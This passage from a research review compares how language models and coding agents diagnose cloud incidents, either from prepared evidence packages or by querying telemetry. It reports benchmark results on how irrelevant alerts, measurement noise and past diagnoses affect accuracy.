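Other kinds of training teach the model how to use evidence rather than to ignore some of it. Lee and colleagues' preference training targeted the point where right and wrong diagnoses diverge. Yang and colleagues rewarded their model for correct answers while it searched its own history, and its score on the log questions rose from 75.0% to 95.3%. In *Continuous Context Management*, Hoy, Celik and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work from a history that the system compacts after every turn. On a simulated shopping task, this worked better than training with the full history for a 4-billion-parameter model, but not for an 8-billion-parameter model.

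Training a model on incidents with routine alerts added could help it ignore irrelevant alerts but also make it miss useful ones. To measure both effects, researchers could test the trained model on two sets of new incidents, one where the added alerts are irrelevant and one where an alert of the same kind reveals the fault. A gain on the first set would be of little use if the model had just learned to skip that kind of alert.

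### One prepared context or an open investigation

Engineers disagree about whether a program should prepare the evidence for the model or the model should gather it. A July 2026 news report, InfoQ's *AI Root Cause Analysis Shifts from Model Reasoning to Context Engineering*, describes a shift towards preparation. On this view, ordinary code should connect the signals and give the model one compact context, which makes results easier to repeat and wrong answers easier to trace to their source. Agents have an advantage in unfamiliar incidents because they can fetch evidence that nobody thought to include, but their failed runs are hard to debug. Most of the companies quoted sell tools for diagnosis or for building agents, including Coroot and Dynatrace, which favour preparation.

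The main evidence in the report is a test by Sivko (2026), a Coroot engineer, described in *The hard part of AI root cause analysis*. Sivko gave eleven models the same prompt of about 9,800 tokens about one incident, in which a testing tool had delayed traffic between a catalogue service and its database. The prompt included misleading signs that the database itself was slow. Five models gave the right cause and a complete fix, with no formatting faults. Four others found the cause but made smaller mistakes. Sivko counts the remaining two as failures. One blamed the database, while the other found the cause and failed only because its repair command named the wrong resource.

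Sivko concludes that the reasoning part of diagnosis "is basically solved", but acknowledges that one incident isn't a benchmark. This incident was also unusually easy in one respect, because the prompt included a system event that named the testing tool's experiment. An accidental fault would leave no such label. The test also didn't involve an agent, so it can't show that preparation works better than investigation.

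Bi and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same 90 faults from eight public collections, after removing signs of the tools that had caused the faults. One program gave the model a single package of evidence with the metrics that had changed, trace statistics, log templates and system events. The alternatives were Codex, which could write its own analysis programs, and an agent that could query the full data. The table shows the percentage of faults for which the first suspect was right.

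| Model | Prepared package | Query agent | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.4 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60.0 | 71.1 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.6 | 78.9 | 85.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 57.8 | 64.4 | 74.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.4 | 84.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2 | – | 86.7 |

Every model did better by investigating than by reading the prepared package. But the package still beat all five published diagnosis agents, the best of which averaged 53.3% across the three models that ran them. In those agents, a program decides part of what the model reads and when. Letting the model choose its next step therefore seems to matter more than whether the system counts as an agent, though Bi and colleagues didn't test this by removing the fixed steps from one of the agents.

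This helps explain an apparent conflict with *EviRCA*, which found that prepared evidence did far better than an agent. EviRCA uses code to turn the telemetry into short cards, one for each abnormal resource of a component, and the model can look up details with a few fixed tools. It solved 40.6–43.9% of the OpenRCA cases. RCA-Agent, the agent published with OpenRCA, solved about 13% with the same models and used 15 to 26 times as many tokens. But RCA-Agent is a poor representative of agents. The model directing its investigation receives only another model's summaries of the data, and in Bi and colleagues' comparison RCA-Agent scored 43.3%, well below Codex.

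Preparation also fails when the program overlooks the fault. In 89.6% of the cases where *EviRCA* failed to explain a network fault in the online shop, the faulty component was missing from the cards. Bi and colleagues found signs of a similar limit. With Luna, the prepared package did not lead to the right answer in any of three attempts for 26% of the faults, compared with 14–16% for the two agents.

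The agents could reach evidence that the package lacked, and they made many more calls to the model, so their lead doesn't prove that they avoided distraction by reading less. A fairer comparison would let an agent query only the package. If the agent still did better than a model that read the whole package at once, reading in small steps would be part of the reason.

Agents have practical drawbacks too, but these depend on the model. Codex's accuracy with Luna ranged from 62% to 76% over three runs of the same 90 faults, which supports the complaint that agents are unpredictable. With GPT-6.1 Sol, accuracy stayed between 86.7% and 87.8%. Cost is a weaker objection than it used to be, since Codex with Luna cost less than one cent per fault.

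## Whether stronger models are still distracted

Most of the losses described so far come from small or outdated models. A stronger model might be harder to distract because it is better at recognizing routine signals and checks its conclusions more often. Testing this would require giving strong and weak models the same cases with and without extra input. Few studies of diagnosis with 2026 models make that exact comparison, but several come close.

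### Finding what changed in a moving object

*TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) tested four agents on three simulated systems: a bouncing ball, a mass moving between two walls on a tilted rail, and a block on a slope under a periodic push. In each simulation, one physical property may change partway through. The agent has to name that property or say that nothing changed. Random guessing would be right 18.9% of the time.

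For the ball, the agent gets its height, its velocity and the impulse of each impact, recorded 400 times a second for ten seconds. If gravity increases after four seconds, the ball's acceleration changes at once. If the ball becomes less bouncy instead, its motion is unaffected until the next impact, when it rebounds less. The agent can analyse the recordings with Python before answering. In a second version of the task, it must submit a program that classifies each recording.

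The team ran both versions at two noise levels, with four times as much measurement error at the higher one. The table shows the percentage of recordings each agent got right, out of 150 per condition.

| Model | Direct answer, low noise | Direct answer, high noise | Program, low noise | Program, high noise | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 73.3 | −11.0 |
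| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.3 | 59.3 | 68.7 | 59.3 | −17.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0 | 56.0 | 73.3 | 54.7 | −19.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 29.3 | 30.0 | 28.0 | 35.3 | +4.0 |

Of the top three models, GPT-5.5 started with the lowest average error rate and lost the fewest percentage points of accuracy. But its error rate doubled, from about 11% to 22%, while Claude's and Gemini's rose by about three quarters. The strongest model therefore coped best if measured by points lost, but not if measured by the proportional rise in errors. MiniMax had little accuracy to lose because it started only about ten points above guessing.

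Each system had only five runs per condition. For direct answers, the top three models fell by an average of 18.7 points (95% confidence interval 8.8 to 28.7). Each model also ran in a different agent program, such as Codex or Claude Code, so the programs may account for some of the differences between models.

### Why the added noise is not distraction

Measurement noise damages the original evidence, so even an ideal reasoner could do worse with noisier readings.

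The team did try to keep the cases solvable. For each measured quantity, it calculated

R = Δ / σ,

where Δ is the typical difference between a recording with the change and one without it, and σ is the typical measurement error. It kept a case only if R was above 2 for at least one quantity at the higher noise level. With a quarter of the error, the same cases would have an R above about 8. Each case also had to pass the same test against a recording in which the property had its new value from the start.

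So the noise didn't completely hide the change, but it may have hidden which property changed. The team applied hand-written rules to recordings without noise to remove cases where two different changes look alike. Two changes that are distinct in a clean recording may still be hard to tell apart once noise is added.

Because the noise is simulated, researchers could calculate how much it would lower an ideal reasoner's score. They would work out how probable each noisy recording is under every possible change, then choose the most likely change. Only a drop beyond the ideal reasoner's would be due to the agent. Bendinelli and colleagues compared the agents with conventional classifiers, but these all scored well below GPT-5.5, so they don't show the best score possible with noisy recordings.

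### A short description and thousands of measurements

In the main tests, the agents also had a written description of the system and three labelled example recordings for each possible answer. At the higher noise level, the team removed either the description or the examples for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| What the team removed | Model | Direct answers | Programs, visible recordings | Programs, new recordings |
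|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | GPT-5.5 | +5.3 | +11.3 | −4.1 |
| Labelled examples | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.7 | +10.7 | +0.4 |
| Description | GPT-5.5 | −32.0 | −28.0 | −23.2 |
| Description | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −24.7 | −20.0 | −11.3 |

Removing the examples raised accuracy, averaged over the three columns, by 4.2 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Gemini, but all six confidence intervals include zero. On direct answers, GPT-5.5 got eight more of the 150 recordings right without the examples, and the interval runs from a loss of 6.7 points to a gain of 16.7. If the gains were real, they would be a clear case of distraction, because the examples were correct and an ideal reasoner would lose nothing by having them.

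The gains also disappeared when the team tested each program on new recordings, using at least 710 instead of ten. Bendinelli and colleagues conclude that the examples may add cost and that no reliable evidence shows they help.

Removing the description lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 20 to 32 points on the recordings the agent could see, and by a statistically significant 11 to 23 points on new ones. This also hid the names of the measured quantities and the possible answers, so it took away several clues at once.

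A larger input is therefore not necessarily more useful. The ball's description is a few short paragraphs, while its 15 labelled recordings contain about 180,000 measurements, yet removing the description did far more harm than removing the recordings. It also increased the tokens GPT-5.5 processed for direct answers from about 1 million to 1.8 million per task, perhaps because the agent had to search the numbers for patterns that the description would have led it to expect.

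### Frontier models on identical OpenRCA prompts

Lee and colleagues compared strong and weak models on the same real telemetry, using the prompts from OpsAgent's processing. Claude Opus 5 solved 10.5% of the OpenRCA incidents and GPT-5.6 Sol 10.6%, almost three times the 3.7–3.9% solved by three open-weight models with 4 to 20 billion parameters.

These scores don't measure how much the false alarms distracted the frontier models, because Lee and colleagues didn't also test the models on prompts without false alarms. The prompts had other weaknesses too. Many queries ask when the fault began, and the first time listed in the prompt was right in fewer than 20% of incidents. Under the all-or-nothing scoring, a wrong time was enough to fail a case.

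Rewriting the prompt improved scores more than using a much stronger model did. With Lee and colleagues' new prompt and without any training, Qwen3-4B averaged about 20%, almost twice what the frontier models scored with the old prompt. The comparison is rough because the 20% comes from 137 incidents set aside for testing. Lee and colleagues didn't test the new prompt on Opus 5 or Sol, so we don't know how much it would have helped them.

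Older models have also scored far higher on OpenRCA with other set-ups. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. The low scores of Opus 5 and Sol therefore can't reflect a fixed limit on what frontier models can diagnose from this telemetry.

### Past diagnoses hurt the stronger models

*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as they investigated incidents with general coding agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code and the others in Codex. The test cases were the last 20% of each system's incidents, about 69 of them from OpenRCA. The study also used RCAEval, a collection of faults injected into three small applications.

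In one condition, the team added three correct diagnoses of similar past incidents to the prompt. In another, it used OpsHarness, which extracts short rules about the system from past diagnoses. OpsHarness tests each rule before keeping it, and the agent loads the detailed rules only when they apply. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent's first diagnosis was completely right, averaged over each collection's three systems.

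| Model | OpenRCA, agent alone | OpenRCA, past diagnoses | OpenRCA, OpsHarness | RCAEval, agent alone | RCAEval, past diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44.9 | 31.2 | 58.0 | 57.4 | 59.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1 | 33.2 | 57.6 | 46.3 | 53.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.9 | 31.2 | 52.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 20.2 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 20.4 | 33.3 |

On OpenRCA, adding past diagnoses lowered the scores of the two stronger models by about 13 points and raised those of the two weaker ones. All four ended up between 28% and 33%. The added diagnoses were correct, and the agents could still query all the telemetry. The stronger models' drop is the best evidence in these studies that a capable 2026 model can be distracted during cloud diagnosis.

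The effect may be smaller than it looks. For GPT-5.5 it comes to about seven cases, and the average gives Telecom's 11 cases as much weight as Market's 30. But both stronger models did worse on all three OpenRCA systems, which would be less likely if the past diagnoses had no effect.

Copying could explain why the same addition didn't cause this harm on RCAEval. Bi and colleagues point out that RCAEval injects faults into only five services per system, so a past diagnosis often names a likely source of the new fault. OpenRCA's bank and shop systems have many more components that could be faulty, so a copied name is usually wrong. Lee and colleagues saw Qwen3-4B copy names from a worked example, but Huang and colleagues don't report how often their agents copied names.

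OpsHarness also gave the agents more to read, yet all four models improved. The difference is probably that its text included rules for interpreting signals, whereas a past diagnosis gives the answer to a different incident. For example, a rule might be that the number of database sessions fluctuates with load and can't support a diagnosis by itself.

One failure shows why such a warning matters. An agent investigating slow responses in the telecom system blamed a host because its network-error counter had jumped the most, but that counter is always noisy under load. The real cause was an overloaded processor in a container, where usage had risen only modestly from almost nothing. Huang and colleagues attribute the mistake to not knowing the system rather than to weak reasoning.

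### Rules that helped with the same evidence

Gopal and Krishnan tested the value of such knowledge more directly by giving GPT-5.2 the same telemetry evidence with different instructions. They used 78 incidents from one of the online shop's two deployments. With a five-step procedure and no rules about particular faults, the model solved 14.1% of them. With added rules drawn from incidents in the other deployment, it solved 35.9%. With rules written from only the names of the faults and metrics, it solved 19.2%, so most of the gain came from what past incidents had revealed.

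The five-step procedure may have made GPT-5.2 worse at diagnosis. The model solved 11 incidents with the procedure and the fault rules, and 22 without them. Deleting only the part of the procedure that favoured whichever anomaly had started first produced a net gain of eight incidents. Neither result was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the effect is real, it shows that a model can be misled by faithfully following an instruction, which is different from being distracted by irrelevant evidence.

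Gopal and Krishnan also cite a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues that ran five models on all of OpenRCA. The most common failures persisted in both weaker and stronger models. Bi and colleagues describe the study as tracing these failures to the agent design the models shared, so the result doesn't necessarily show that model strength makes no difference. A model that sees the data only through another model's summaries can't recover a detail the summaries left out.

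### What improves in newer models

Bi and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, the newest frontier model in any of these diagnosis studies. Its prompts with the prepared package averaged about 242,000 tokens, but Astra did almost as well by reading the package as by investigating with Codex, with a difference of four faults out of 90.

The other models did worse when reading the package than when investigating with Codex, by 8.5 points for GPT-6 Luna, 10.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 12.6 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 16.6 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. This gap doesn't shrink steadily as models get stronger. Astra's small gap suggests that it handles a long, mixed prompt well, but it also ran with a higher reasoning setting, and the two methods gave it different evidence.

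Sol, the stronger model, queried about 12% of each system's components, while Luna queried 16% with Codex and 21% with the query agent. Yet Sol's accuracy was 14 to 18 percentage points higher. Sol queried the faulty component in only a few more cases per hundred than Luna did, so most of its lead must come from how it interpreted the evidence. Luna often queried the faulty component but then named something else as the cause.

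Sol was also more consistent. Over three attempts with each agent, Luna's answers were right in some attempts and wrong in others for 32–36% of the faults, compared with 7–8% for Sol. Giving either model more time to reason made it run more queries but raised accuracy by only two to four points; the extra evidence helped little unless the model also weighed it better.

Faults in host machines remained difficult. Codex correctly diagnosed 63.6% of host faults and 81.4% of service faults, averaged over the models tested. The agents mentioned the faulty machine in 85–90% of runs, but their wrong diagnoses mostly named a program running on it. Riddell and colleagues found that older models similarly overlooked hosts when trace alerts were present. However, Bi and colleagues tested only 11 host faults and didn't repeat those tests without traces.

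The query agent did worse on cases with more kinds of data. It was right 95.6% of the time on the ten faults that came with metrics alone, but 60.1% of the time on the 17 that also had traces, logs and system events. These were different faults in different systems, so the 17 may have been harder for other reasons. To measure distraction, the researchers would have to remove the extra data from those 17 cases and run the agents again.

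### Where the newest models remain untested

Outside cloud diagnosis, stronger models generally lose less accuracy, but they still lose some. In Nadkarni and Omar's medical cases, the misleading details hurt the three frontier models less than the main panel, but the frontier models still lost more than half of their accuracy. Those details were hints rather than irrelevant text. In the long-context tests, four models scored lower on long texts when the evidence was scattered, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

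Models still have much room to improve on newer diagnosis benchmarks. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) asks agents to diagnose incidents in cloud software, and frontier models scored below 50% on it in May. *ORCA-Bench*, by Gong, Choi and colleagues, tests agents in settings that resemble an engineer's on-call work. Both are closer to real incidents than TraceBench is, but a low score on either could come from missing knowledge, a poor search or distraction.

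Other benchmarks also check the path to the answer. In *OpenRCA 2.0* (2026), Fang, Yang and colleagues start from a known fault and trace its effects forward, which gives them a labelled path for each of 500 incidents. *Cloud-OpsBench* scores the evidence an agent gathers. It uses recorded snapshots, so the same query returns the same result for every agent. In *DataTrace* (2026), Fang and colleagues found that many correct answers were not properly grounded in the evidence. A model could therefore follow irrelevant signals and still name the right component, and a test that counts only final answers would not detect this.

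None of the diagnosis studies described here tested the newest frontier models on the same incidents with and without added false alarms. Lee and colleagues tested Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only with the false alarms. Bi and colleagues tested Astra without added noise, and their budget didn't cover Anthropic's Fable and Opus models or Google's Argon.

Their evidence packages would be a good starting point for the missing test, which would add routine alerts in one set of runs and neutral text in another. Astra scored 82.2% on the original packages, which is high enough to detect a drop, whereas the frontier models that started at about 10% had too few correct answers to show one.
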